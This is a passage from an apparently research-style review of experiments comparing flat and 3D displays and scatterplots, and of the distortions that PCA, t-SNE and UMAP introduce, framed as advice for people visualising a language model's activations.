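Students were fastest with the shadow. They gave 36 wrong answers in 160 trials with it, but 34 were off by only half a cube, so they had nearly always understood which cube the ball was above. They made the fewest errors with the two combined displays, at moderate speed. With the pair of 3D views, they were slow and made many errors, some of them large. Half of the students who used the pair felt that the two views sometimes contradicted each other, although they knew that they didn't.

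This confirms the navy group's finding that a pair of 3D views works badly, but not its finding that flat views work well, because flat views alone were also slow and inaccurate here. The slant may have made the flat views harder to read. Students also improved more with practice on this display than on any other, so experienced users might do much better with it. With only eight people per display, differences in spatial ability could also have affected the ranking.

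The success of the shadow display is consistent with a proposal by Christopher Wickens and colleagues that 3D views suit tasks that combine several dimensions, while flat views suit tasks that need only one or two. The navy group's result had seemed to refute this, because locating the ball takes all three dimensions. But Tory and colleagues point out that people using the navy group's two 3D views had to rotate one mentally to match it with the other. The shadow display avoids that work by using a single 3D view with a good height cue, and people's answers with it were quick and nearly right.

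Shadows don't always help, however. In *Effect of computer graphics enhancements on spatial performance using perspective displays*, neither shading nor shadows improved people's judgements of direction or elevation, but being able to rotate the scene significantly improved their judgements of elevation. Tory and colleagues note that a shadow is useful only if the light is in the right place, and that shadows are hard to interpret in dense scenes.

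In their next experiment, the same 40 students tilted a plane until it cut a ring in half, the way a knife slices a bagel. A 3D view alone was the fastest display but gave significantly larger errors than flat slices or the orientation icon. In trials that happened to show the ring from the side, the 3D view was as accurate as the other displays. With the combined displays, students tended to get the plane roughly right in the 3D view and then adjust it in the slices, much as the navy group had recommended. A display that cut the 3D object open to show the slices inside it did badly because students had to keep switching slices on and off.

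Viewers could not rotate the scene in these displays. Tory and colleagues allowed rotation in a smaller study, in which eight people placed a box around an abnormality in a scan of a tomato. One approach used the 3D view alone, rotating it to produce flat views. A person would turn the tomato until the camera pointed straight down one axis, position the box in the other two dimensions, then repeat this from another side.

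*3D Visualisations Should Not be Displayed Alone* (Roberts, Mearman and colleagues, 2021) goes further, arguing that every 3D view needs other kinds of view beside it. Roberts and colleagues draw on displays they built. Their first two tools for studying sediment in estuaries had one dominant 3D view, and the final version placed the 3D view among linked charts. In a display of prehistoric standing stones, carvings that were hard to see in a realistic rendering became obvious after the designers removed the surface texture or changed the lighting. These cases show only what the designers found useful, because Roberts and colleagues did not measure users' performance. The experiments in this section support their advice for precise tasks, although the small gain in the antenna study suggests that simply adding a second view may not help much.

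### Preference and confidence

People often like 3D displays more than their performance justifies. Smallman and colleagues report that naval users consistently and strongly preferred them. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) use the title phrase to mean a misplaced faith in realistic displays, which they think designers and users share. A later paper, *Naïve Realism: Folk Fallacies in the Design and Use of Visual Displays*, supports the theory with two experiments on terrain tasks and attributes the faith to three popular misconceptions about perception. Realism appeals to people partly because seeing the real world feels effortless. But Smallman and colleagues point out that people misjudge depth in the real world too, so even a perfectly realistic display would not make them accurate.

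The same group found a similar problem with realistic symbols on military displays. People repeatedly misidentified miniature pictures of aircraft because many aircraft look alike. Abstract symbols were easier to tell apart, but the pictures were better for showing which way a craft was heading and whether it was an aircraft or a ship. A hybrid, with an abstract symbol inside a simplified outline, matched or beat both on every attribute tested.

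Van Orden and Broyles (2000), in *Visuospatial task performance as a function of two- and three-dimensional display presentation techniques*, tested qualified air traffic controllers on flat and 3D displays. Flat displays were at least as good as 3D ones for judging speed and altitude, but a laser display that drew the aircraft in a real volume of space was best for avoiding collisions.

Preference can also be a good guide to accuracy. The students in Tory and colleagues' ball experiment gave their highest ratings to the two combined displays, which also produced the fewest errors. Their confidence, which they rated from 1 to 7 after every trial, was less informative because it was fairly high with all five displays, including those on which they did badly.

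The ring experiment tested confidence more directly. After each of 16 trials, students estimated their error in degrees. Those with the 3D view underestimated their errors, and those with flat slices overestimated them, a significant difference (p = 0.041). The difference disappeared when the ring appeared from the side. Tory and colleagues suggest that from a poor viewpoint, students couldn't always see the plane move relative to the ring, so they couldn't tell that it was still wrong. The groups were small, but the mechanism is plausible. It would apply to any picture in which a large difference in depth makes a small difference on the screen.

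### Data with no physical layout

Judging which dots are closest together in a 3D map of activations is a relative-position task, so an overseer is likely to do it poorly without a well-chosen viewpoint or some other aid. A cloud of dots also fits St. John and colleagues' description of the worst case, small objects separated by empty space.

The advantage of 3D views for understanding shape is less certain to carry over to activations. It was large for blocks, which have right angles and equal edges, and smaller for terrain, which has neither but has a continuous shaded surface. A cloud of activations has none of these. If the trend continues, a still 3D view of a cloud would help very little, and any advantage would have to come mostly from rotation, which the navy experiments did not include.

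Flat views also make it harder to match points between views. People in the block experiments had to match only one ball across three views, but an overseer with 5,000 dots can't tell by eye which dot in one flat plot corresponds to which dot in another. Linked highlighting, which Roberts and colleagues recommend for displays with several views, would solve this for a few selected dots but wouldn't help the overseer see the shape of the whole cloud.

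In a physical scene the ball really is above one particular cube, but on a map of activations, dimension reduction may already have misplaced the dots. Several students using Tory and colleagues' shadow display asked for a ruler or measured the gap with their hands. Software that still holds the original activations can do better than a ruler by printing the distance between two of them in all 2,304 dimensions, using the overseer's chosen metric.

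## Experiments with 3D scatterplots of abstract data

In a scatterplot of abstract data, positions represent numbers that have no natural place in space, such as the acidity and alcohol content of wines. Maps of activations also show abstract data, so experiments with these scatterplots should be a better guide to them than experiments with blocks and landscapes, but the results conflict. In a very large comparison, 3D plots almost never revealed groups that flat plots had missed. In a later experiment, most people saw a shape in a rotating 3D cloud of dots that almost nobody could find in flat views of the same dots.

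These experiments used different tasks, kinds of data and depth cues, and those differences explain most of the conflict between their results.

### Telling labelled groups apart

Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013), in *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, asked which display best shows whether known groups in a dataset are separate. In a small pilot test, they found that the results depended on the dataset rather than the viewer, so they had two trained coders judge plots from 75 datasets instead of having many people judge plots from a few.

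Thirty-one of the datasets were real and 44 were artificial. The median dataset had 500 points, 5 groups and 7 dimensions, and the largest number of dimensions was 159. Sedlmair and colleagues reduced each dataset with PCA, a version of PCA that is less affected by outliers, t-SNE, and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve the distances between points. The software failed on 28 of the 300 reductions. The researchers drew each of the other 272 as a flat plot, a scatterplot matrix and a 3D plot that the coders could rotate, which made 816 displays.

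Colours marked the groups. Each coder scored every group from 1 (not separate at all) to 5 (clearly separate). Each gave 5,460 scores, which took about 80 hours.

Sedlmair and colleagues then counted the datasets for which each display was worth using. They chose the matrix over the flat plot only if it raised the score of at least one group by 2 points or more, and the 3D plot only if it beat both the flat plot and the matrix by that margin. Otherwise, they treated the flat plot as good enough. The table gives the counts.

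| Reduction method | Flat plot was enough | Matrix added something | 3D added something | No display showed the groups | Software failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 43 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Outlier-resistant PCA | 36 | 17 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| MDS | 47 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| t-SNE | 49 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Any of the four | 63 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the results for an analyst who can try all four methods. For this analyst, a flat plot was enough for 63 of the 75 datasets, and 3D never added anything. Switching to another reduction method usually helped more than adding a dimension to the display.

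The few successes for 3D came from artificial datasets. Sedlmair and colleagues included 24 datasets with entangled groups to test 3D where it was most likely to help. One had three long, thin groups that no linear projection to 2D can fully separate, but they overlapped so little in the 2D PCA plot that they were easy to tell apart. In another dataset, with 15 groups entangled in 15 dimensions, PCA and MDS left the groups mixed, but a 2D t-SNE plot separated all of them.

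Bias probably doesn't explain the result, although one of the coders was Sedlmair and the team had expected 3D to do badly. The coders' scores agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.858, where 1 is perfect agreement), even though one tended to prefer 3D plots and the other preferred flat ones.

The scoring rule is a bigger concern because a 3D plot may have lost to a matrix that contained more information. A matrix can show more than three dimensions, and the ones that the coders found useful had 4.1 on average. Sedlmair and colleagues also did not time the coders, but assumed from earlier research that rotating a 3D plot takes longer than scanning a matrix. Their count is strong evidence that 3D is rarely necessary for checking labelled groups, but weaker evidence that people read 3D plots badly.

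### Searching and comparing

When people search for items in a map, the difficulty of using a third dimension can cancel the benefit of the information it adds. Steve Westerman and Timothy Cribbin published an experiment in 2000 in which people searched for items in flat and 3D maps. According to Sedlmair and colleagues, people did as well or better with the flat map even when it held only 50 to 70% as much of the data's variance as the 3D map. For example, if the 3D map held 60% of the variance, a flat map with only 30 to 42% could work just as well.

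Westerman, Collins and Cribbin (2005), in *Browsing a document collection represented in two- and three-dimensional virtual information space*, followed this up with a virtual space in which documents with similar content lay close together. They varied the number of dimensions and how well distance matched similarity. Sedlmair and colleagues describe the results as less conclusive, but people had to move around much more in the 3D space, and in the 2D space they searched more exhaustively in about the same time.

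Gregory Newby tested a 3D map without a flat one for comparison. He found that people could get around in it but had trouble judging distances and became disoriented. Research on depth perception would predict this, since estimating the distance between separate dots is a metric judgement.

Virtual reality might help with this problem because it supplies stereo and lets the viewer move naturally. In 2017 Jorge Wagner Filho and colleagues compared flat plots, 3D plots on a screen and 3D plots in virtual reality, all showing dimension-reduced data. People had to find a point's nearest neighbours and the nearest group, identify outliers and compare two groups. *The Impact of Immersion on Cluster Identification Tasks* (Kraus, Weiler and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in this study were faster with the flat plots and found them slightly more intuitive, but were slightly more accurate in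 virtual reality. An overseer checking for dangerous behaviour might reasonably accept slower work in exchange for fewer mistakes.

### A shape hidden from every side

Gruchalla and colleagues wanted a clear case in which flat views fail. They took three computer models that are standard in graphics research (a bunny, a teapot and a cow) and turned each into a cloud of dots by sampling points from its surface. They then hid it in four steps:

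1. They placed the dotted model at the centre of three concentric spheres.
2. They chose random positions on the spheres.
3. At each position they put a shapeless blob, made of dots sampled in the same way as the model's.
4. They adjusted the density of the blobs so that the whole cloud was thick in the middle and thinned out smoothly, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

The blobs matter because scattered random dots would have differed in texture from the bunny's surface and might have revealed the bunny. After the last step, a flat projection from any direction looks like a round, featureless smudge.

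On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, 128 people looked at these clouds and chose whether each showed a dragon, a bunny, a cow, a teapot or nothing. They saw each cloud in four ways: rotating, sliding across the screen, moving towards or away from the viewer, and as three still, flat views from the front, top and side. The animations used perspective but no stereo.

| Hidden shape | Rotating | Sliding across | Moving nearer or farther | Three flat views |
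|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | 81% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
| Teapot | 72% | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Cow | 46% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

Each figure is the percentage of people who named the right shape. Random guessing would give 20%, but people who saw no shape usually answered "nothing", so many scores are lower. Some participants may have been careless, but the 91 who passed every attention check did only slightly better.

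People must have found the bunny from the way its dots moved relative to the rest as the picture rotated, a cue called structure from motion. No single angle would have revealed it, because any still frame would have shown only a smudge.

Gruchalla and colleagues don't establish why the other movements failed, but geometry may explain it. Suppose two dots lie straight ahead of the camera, at distances of 10 and 12. In a perspective picture, a dot's sideways position on the screen is proportional to its sideways position in space divided by its distance, so both dots appear at 0. If the cloud slides 1 unit sideways, they move to 1/10 and 1/12. The gap between them is then 0.017, about what turning the cloud 5 degrees around their midpoint would produce. A quarter turn would put them side by side at a distance of 11, with a gap of 2/11, or 0.18. Sliding the cloud farther would separate the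 dots more, but the cloud would soon leave the picture.

Moving the cloud straight towards the camera is even less useful, because both dots stay at 0 however close they come. Dots away from the centre of the picture separate a little, but the hidden shapes were in the middle, where this cue is weakest.

The same geometry may explain why Gruchalla and colleagues, to their surprise, easily saw the shapes of their clouds in an immersive virtual environment, with or without stereo. Their heads mostly shifted position and hardly turned, but someone who moves half a metre sideways while looking at a cloud one metre away changes their viewing direction by about 27 degrees. For a cloud that close, moving one's head is nearly as good as rotating the cloud.

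It's less clear how well the result applies to real data, because the participants were looking for familiar shapes from a known list, which an overseer wouldn't have. Gruchalla and colleagues accept that nobody will find a bunny in data after dimensionality reduction, but they point to earlier researchers who described a shape with "horns" in a 3D t-SNE plot. The clouds also differed in density, with the bunny the least crowded and the cow the most, so we can't tell whether the cow was harder to see because of its shape or because of the crowding.

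Overseers would also want to know whether rotation makes people see shapes that aren't there. One cloud contained no shape, but it tests this only weakly because "nothing" was the default answer.

### Counting clusters without labels

Kraus and colleagues ran their own experiment without colouring the dots by group. Eighteen people had to point at every cluster in a cloud and report the total. The clusters included balls, discs, spirals and rings, with 1,000 or 3,000 randomly placed dots between them. Each person used four displays: a still scatterplot matrix, a 3D plot on a monitor that they could rotate with a mouse, a cube one metre wide on a table in virtual reality, and a cloud three metres wide that they could walk around inside.

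| Display | Clusters missed (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot matrix | 16.7% | 90 seconds |
| 3D plot on a monitor | 14.3% | 62 seconds |
| Virtual table | 0% | 72 seconds |
| Virtual room | 0% | 75 seconds |

People missed significantly more clusters with the matrix than with any other display. No two displays differed significantly in time.

Video recordings suggest that one reason for the errors was double counting. People counted the same cluster twice nine times, seven with the matrix and two with the 3D plot on the monitor. Viewers of a matrix have to work out which cluster in one panel matches a cluster in the next, while viewers of a rotating plot can follow the cluster as it moves.

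Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured 3D in several ways. They created the data in three dimensions, so the 3D plots left nothing out. They expect the matrix would have performed best if the data had had more than three dimensions. Two-thirds of the participants had little or no experience with matrices, and the matrix was the only display that participants couldn't view from different angles.

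The experiment also did not test showing each dataset in one flat plot. Kraus and colleagues ruled out PCA because it can merge clusters, and they show an example in which only four of six clusters remained clearly distinct. They ruled out t-SNE because its settings need adjusting for each dataset. The experiment therefore excluded the strategy that worked best for Sedlmair's coders, trying several reduction methods and looking at a flat plot of each.

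Virtual reality seems to help only if people can keep the whole cloud in view. Nine of the 18 participants complained of a poor overview in the virtual room, where they walked about 32 metres on average, compared with 17 metres around the table. Half preferred the table and nobody preferred the matrix. In an earlier test of 3D plots of reduced data, Ronak Etemadpour and colleagues found that people recognised overall patterns no better in an immersive room with stereo than on an ordinary screen. The researchers had expected the room to help, but many people apparently lost track of the overall picture there.

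### Depth cues in still and moving plots

Figures in research papers can't rotate, and many provide few other depth cues. Papaphilippou and Hederman, in *Empirical Study on the Use of 3D Scatterplots as 2D Figures*, measured how much each cue helps. They showed still plots of ten dots to 57 staff and students and asked for the x, y and z coordinates of one marked dot. Each coordinate was a whole number from 0 to 9. About 31 people answered for each of the 11 designs. The error was the 3D distance between the reported and true positions.

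The worst design was a nearly orthographic view with no added cues, which is close to what some common plotting software produces. Its field of view was 3 degrees, so the camera was far away and zoomed in. Widening the field of view to 75 degrees, which brings the camera much closer and strengthens perspective, reduced the error by a factor of 1.4 and the time by a factor of 1.1. If the camera looks straight at a box that just fills the picture, a dot on the back wall looks only 5% smaller than an identical dot at the front when the field of view is 3 degrees, and 61% smaller when it is 75 degrees.

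Fog (simulated haze) made almost no difference. Colouring the dots by their distance from the viewer didn't help much either, although people hadn't been trained to read such colours. When the dots already had shadows on the walls of the plot, adding the colours left the error about the same and slowed people down.

Lines from each dot to the walls were far more effective. The point where a line meets a wall shows two of the dot's coordinates on a printed grid, and a line to another wall gives the third. With three lines per dot, the error was 5.2 times lower than in the worst design, and people were 1.7 times faster. Two lines worked about as well as three, which makes sense because two already give all three coordinates.

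These lines help because they let viewers read depth from a scale instead of perceiving it, much as coloured contours did for height on a map. They suit a plot with ten dots but would hide the data on one with 5,000, so an overseer's software could draw them only for a few selected dots. They would also help little on a t-SNE map, where the coordinates have no meaning.

Stereo has a smaller effect on still plots. In *Evaluating the Influence of Stereoscopy on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots*, van Onzenoodt, Kreiser and colleagues (2017) asked ten students where a coloured cluster lay along one axis, with three possible answers and a 25-second limit. The students were right 93% of the time with flat plots, 79% with stereo 3D and 74% with ordinary 3D. They tended to take longer with both kinds of 3D.

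None of the differences was statistically significant. Each display received 100 answers, so the advantage of stereo over ordinary 3D amounts to only five answers. The task was also easier with the flat plots, because van Onzenoodt and colleagues made them by dropping the depth coordinate and did not ask about it. A fairer test would have required people to report all three coordinates and given them as many flat views as they needed.

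Motion probably matters more than stereo. In 1996 Colin Ware and Glenn Franck published an experiment with networks of dots joined by lines. According to a summary by van Onzenoodt and colleagues, stereo let people understand networks 1.6 times as large, the gain was greater when the picture also responded to the viewer's head movements, and motion was the more important cue. The lines may have helped, since connected objects look more solid in motion than separate dots.

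Removing a depth cue sometimes makes a plot easier to read. In virtual reality, a dot 10 centimetres from the eye covers a hundred times the area of the same dot a metre away, so a few nearby dots can block the view. Stenholt (2014), in *On the Benefits of Using Constant Visual Angle Glyphs*, drew every dot at the same size on the screen, whatever its distance, and asked people wearing a headset to find and select a box-shaped group. The constant size made the group easier to see when other dots cluttered the view, and did no harm when there was no clutter.

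This can be reconciled with the benefit of a wide field of view, which makes near dots larger. Papaphilippou and Hederman's participants had to locate one dot in a still picture and needed every available depth cue. Stenholt's participants could move, which already gave them a better depth cue, so they gained more from a clear view.

Stenholt also found that structures became easier to perceive above certain densities of dots. A group of only a few dots could therefore go unnoticed even in a good 3D display, which would be a problem for an overseer looking for a behaviour that appears in only a handful of inputs.

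### When a third dimension helps

These experiments can be reconciled if flat plots are enough for separating labelled groups, while rotation helps when a structure is truly three-dimensional and hidden from every side. Sedlmair and colleagues' count supports the first claim, and Gruchalla and colleagues' hidden shapes support the second. A small 2010 experiment by J. D. Ruvalcaba, described by van Onzenoodt and colleagues, is consistent with this. People looked for clusters and outliers in a flat plot, a matrix and a moving 3D plot. Their performance depended more on the dataset than on the display, but 3D could be efficient when clusters overlapped, and flat plots were better when clusters were well separated.

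Kraus and colleagues' result fits less well, because people missed more clusters with the matrix than with the 3D plots, even though the researchers had made sure that every cluster was visible somewhere in the matrix. This is probably because the clusters weren't labelled by colour. In Sedlmair and colleagues' matrices, each group had the same colour in every panel, so the coders could recognise it at once. Without colours, people have to match the groups across panels themselves, and rotation helps them do it. So rotation can be useful even when nothing is hidden, if the alternative is several flat views of unlabelled dots. Linked highlighting, which Kraus and colleagues' matrix didn't offer, might remove much of this advantage.

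The value of a 3D scatterplot also depends on what the viewer wants to know about the structure. Two rings linked like those in a chain cross somewhere in every straight-line projection, so no flat plot made this way can separate them completely. A flat t-SNE plot can place them side by side, which shows which dots belong together but removes the evidence that the rings were linked, because rings on a flat page can't be. Someone who wants to know the shape has to look at it in three dimensions or compute a measure of it. Gruchalla and colleagues' participants had a question about shape, unlike Sedlmair and colleagues' coders.

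An overseer's choice of display would then depend on the task. A few flat plots made with different reduction methods should be enough to check whether a model represents honest and deceptive answers differently, because each dot already has a label. An overseer looking for unexpected groups has no labels and could reasonably add a rotating view. The case for rotation is strongest when the overseer is studying the shape of a single representation, such as whether it forms a ring.

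These predictions are all based on data with far fewer dimensions than a model's activations. The clouds for which 3D worked better had exactly three dimensions, so the display showed all of the data. Half of Sedlmair and colleagues' datasets had seven or fewer dimensions, and the largest had 159, compared with 2,304 in a small Gemma model. If a representation occupies only three of those dimensions, and the overseer knows which three, the hidden bunny is a fair comparison. Otherwise, rotation will help the overseer see the shape of the reduced cloud, which may differ from the shape of the activations.

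## What is lost when thousands of dimensions become two or three

Rotating a 3D scatterplot can correct a misjudged depth, but it can't restore what dimension reduction removed before the computer drew any dots.

Some sets of points can't be drawn on a page without changing the distances between them. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. In three dimensions the limit is four, and in d dimensions it is d + 1. A model with 4,096 numbers per activation could have 4,097 activations that are all equally far apart, but any two- or three-dimensional map of them would show some pairs as closer than others.

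Counting distances leads to the same conclusion. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, an interactive article on reading such maps, points out that n points have (n² − n)/2 distances between them, but a flat map can enforce only 2n − 3. For 2,600 activations, that is 5,197 of 3,378,700 distances. A third dimension raises the number to 3n − 6, or 7,794.

When there are many points, a map in two or three dimensions usually cannot keep all neighbours closer together than non-neighbours, even if it does not preserve other distances. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for nearly all possible lists of which pairs are neighbours, the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

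A point with many neighbours that aren't neighbours of one another is hard to show in two or three dimensions. In a plane, only five dots can lie less than 1 unit from a central dot and still be at least 1 unit from one another, compared with 12 in three-dimensional space. The theorem covers lists chosen at random, but real data are more orderly. Chains and rings, for example, fit easily into two dimensions.

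### How much a linear projection keeps

The loss is easiest to calculate for an isotropic Gaussian cloud, in which every coordinate of every point comes independently from the same bell curve. Suppose a linear projection keeps k of the d dimensions. The cloud looks the same from all directions, so it doesn't matter which k they are. For any two points, let sᵢ be the squared difference between their i-th coordinates. Then:

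true squared distance = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d

squared distance on the map = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

The terms are independent, and each has the same variance, v. The true squared distance therefore has variance dv, and the map's has variance kv. Their covariance is also kv, because they share only the first k terms. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

kv / √(kv × dv) = √(k/d)

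The correlation is 0.82 when going from 3 dimensions to 2, but only 0.022 from 4,096 to 2 and 0.027 from 4,096 to 3.

Depth perception can contribute little when the data have thousands of dimensions. If the data have only three, a viewer who recovers depth perfectly raises the correlation from 0.82 to 1. If the data have 4,096, perfect depth recovery raises it from 0.022 to 0.027. Rotating the cloud only mixes the three coordinates that the computer kept, and the other 4,093 have no effect on any view. To recover any of those, the software has to compute a new projection from the original activations.

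Real activations should do better than this because their variance is concentrated in some directions. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the variance of sᵢ is proportional to λᵢ², and the correlation becomes

√[(λ₁² + … + λ_k²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)]

Squaring gives the largest directions extra weight. In the Wikipedia example from de Bodt and colleagues' review, the first two of 768 directions held 6.6% of the variance. If those two had equal shares and the remaining variance were spread evenly, the correlation would be 0.81, compared with 0.05 for an isotropic cloud. But if the next eight directions held 3% each, the correlation would drop to 0.47. So even for Gaussian data, the share of variance on a PCA map does not determine how well the map preserves distances.

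PCA keeps the directions with the highest variance, which are not always the most important ones. A feature that responds to only a handful of inputs adds little to the total variance, so PCA may discard the direction that an overseer most needs to see.

### What t-SNE and UMAP optimise

t-SNE and UMAP can bend and cut the data, which lets them keep more neighbours together than a linear projection can. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE. For each point i, the algorithm first gives every other point j an affinity, which depends on the distance dᵢⱼ between them in the original space:

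p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₘ exp(−dᵢₘ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points m other than i, so the affinities for each point add up to 1. The algorithm chooses a width σᵢ for each point so that its affinities spread over roughly as many neighbours as the perplexity setting specifies. It then adds p(j|i) to p(i|j) and divides by 2n to get one number, pᵢⱼ, for each pair.

On the map, each pair gets a number qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + squared map distance), scaled so that these also add up to 1. The algorithm moves the dots to minimise

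Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

UMAP works similarly. It links each point to its nearest neighbours (15 by default), assigns each link a strength, and looks for a layout that produces similar strengths on the map.

t-SNE penalises missing neighbours more than false ones. Two true neighbours drawn far apart, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, add 0.046 to the sum that t-SNE minimises. Two distant points drawn close together, with those values swapped, contribute almost nothing. They raise the sum only indirectly, by using up some of the total q and leaving less for other pairs. When the neighbours can't all fit, though, the map will have both kinds of error.

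Cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot are misleading because each point has its own width, σ. Suppose two well-separated clusters have the same internal pattern, but one is ten times as wide. Its σ values will also be ten times as large, so its affinities will be the same, and nothing in them will make t-SNE draw it larger.

Gaps are misleading for a different reason. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE map, because the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) both shrink by the factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose two clusters have squared distances of 1 within each cluster and 9 between them, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 100 changes the squared distances to 101 and 109. Points in different clusters are then only 4% farther apart than points in the same one, but the map is the same.

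Bergam and colleagues used this fact to prove that any t-SNE map, however sharply clustered, could also have come from data in which all the points are almost equally far apart. They then built such a counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The two t-SNE maps were nearly indistinguishable, although the new data were much less clustered. UMAP plots of both datasets also showed clear clusters.

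Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the same property may help t-SNE reveal clusters hidden by noise. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds about the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that amount. Other researchers had already proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the original space. But a viewer can't infer a large gap in the data from a clear gap on the map.

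Outliers tend to disappear in t-SNE plots because even a very remote point has affinities that add up to 1, so t-SNE places it near other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions with the others, while PCA kept most of them separate.

Adding a single point can make a map hide clusters that exist in the data. In a Gaussian cloud with 2,000 dimensions, two points are typically about √4,000, or 63, standard deviations apart, but each is only about √2,000, or 45, from the centre, so a point placed at the centre is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. When Bergam and colleagues added one such point to a dataset of 400 points in two clusters, the clusters vanished from the t-SNE map. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but several could change its clusters considerably.

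They also tried this on 2,225 BBC news articles, each of which the language model RoBERTa had turned into 1,024 numbers. This test is the closest of theirs to a map of a model's activations. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the score for how well the map separated the five topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topics as clear as before, so a viewer would have had little sign of the outliers.

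Checking a map by running the method several times can give false reassurance. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. For some datasets, the apparent number of clusters differed between runs. But a featureless 3D Gaussian cloud gave almost the same map every time, with the same false patches of high and low density. Adding a little random noise to the data before each run helped expose these patches.

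### Measuring false and missing neighbours

World maps show both kinds of error. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit, 2017) gives the example of a see-through globe flattened onto a page, which puts Washington next to Antananarivo in Madagascar. A Mercator map avoids this but cuts the globe open, so Alaska is far from Russia.

Two common measures count these errors. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, and continuity penalises missing ones. For N points and the K nearest neighbours of each, both have the form

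1 − [2 / (NK(2N − 3K − 1))] × (sum of penalties)

Trustworthiness penalises each of a point's K nearest neighbours on the map that wasn't among its K nearest in the original space. The penalty is the neighbour's rank in the original space minus K. Continuity penalises each of the point's K nearest neighbours in the original space that is missing from its K nearest on the map, and the penalty is the neighbour's rank on the map minus K. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

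Suppose five points, A to E, lie on a ring at 0, 80, 150, 225 and 320 degrees. With K = 1, the formula becomes 1 minus the sum of penalties divided by 15. If a map cuts the ring between E and A and unrolls it into a line, only A and E lose their nearest neighbours:

| Point | Nearest on the ring | Nearest on the line | Trustworthiness penalty | Continuity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | B | 1 | 3 |
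| B | C | C | 0 | 0 |
| C | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| D | C | C | 0 | 0 |
| E | A | D | 1 | 3 |

Trustworthiness is 1 − 2/15, or 0.87, and continuity is 1 − 6/15, or 0.60. The cut lowers continuity more because it sends A and E to opposite ends of the line, whereas their new neighbours were already their second-nearest points.

Flattening the ring onto the diameter through A gives 0.80 for trustworthiness and 0.73 for continuity. Continuity falls even though a linear projection never moves two points farther apart, because the measure uses ranks. B and C end up slightly closer, but C drops from first to fourth among B's nearest neighbors because three other points are now even closer to B.

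A good score doesn't guarantee that the visible clusters are real. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points evenly at random over a plane. PCA reproduced the plane perfectly, while t-SNE broke it into clumps with gaps between them. Trustworthiness barely differed between the two maps, because small movements can open a visible gap without changing most points' neighbours.

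Their alternative, the Gap Index, measures the empty space between the dots. It divides the map into triangles with dots at the corners and compares each triangle's share of the total area on the map with its share in the original space. The difference, divided by the larger share, gives a distortion between −1 and 1. For example, a triangle that covers 4% of the map but only 1% of the original area scores 0.75, meaning the map has stretched it.

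The index correctly identified the false gaps in the plane, but it may work less well for activations. Ros and colleagues warn that in a space with many dimensions, all the triangles can have similar areas. The index would then mostly reflect how crowded the dots are on the map.

### What a third dimension adds to the map

In *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of 2D and 3D Projection Techniques*, Tian, Zhai and colleagues (2021) measured how much a third dimension helps. They applied 29 dimensionality reduction methods to eight datasets, once in 2D and once in 3D. For each projection, they calculated trustworthiness and continuity with K = 7, and the rank correlation between original and projected distances.

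On average, 3D improved trustworthiness by 0.05, continuity by 0.02 and the correlation by 0.03. The best methods, including t-SNE and UMAP, gained almost nothing. Hessian LLE, a less common method, gained the most, improving by about 12% in trustworthiness and 8% in continuity.

Seven of the datasets had between 8 and 30 dimensions, and PCA needed only 5 to 10 directions to capture 95% of their variance. The eighth, a collection of Reuters news articles, had 1,000 dimensions, and PCA needed 696 directions. Tian and colleagues argue that if 3D adds little for data with so few dimensions, it is unlikely to add more when there are many. The √(k/d) calculation supports this argument, at least for linear projections.

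They also asked four data scientists to compare 192 pairs of maps, each with a flat version and a 3D version they could rotate. Colours showed which of the original variables varied least around each dot. The data scientists rated both maps equally poor in 43 pairs. In about 80% of the remaining pairs they rated both equally good, and in the rest they preferred 2D and 3D about equally often. One participant said the flat map would have won in about 80% of the equally good cases if the effort of rotating the 3D one had counted.

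Their comments explain their preferences. In a 3D UMAP map of pollution data, they could see a cluster that wasn't visible in the flat version. But 3D t-SNE tended to spread the dots over a ball, with some inside, which made it hard to see which were close together. Outliers were also easier to spot on flat maps because in 3D they could be in front of or behind the main mass.

The study is weak evidence about how well anyone reads the maps, because only four people took part and they gave ratings rather than answering questions about the data. The colours also relied on variables with clear meanings, such as the alcohol content of wine. The individual numbers in an activation seldom have such meanings, so the colours would help an overseer less.

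### Misuse and defence

Many people who use these maps don't understand them well. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* cites a survey by Sedlmair and colleagues of 22 people who had used dimension reduction to analyse data. Of these, 13 struggled and 6 failed.

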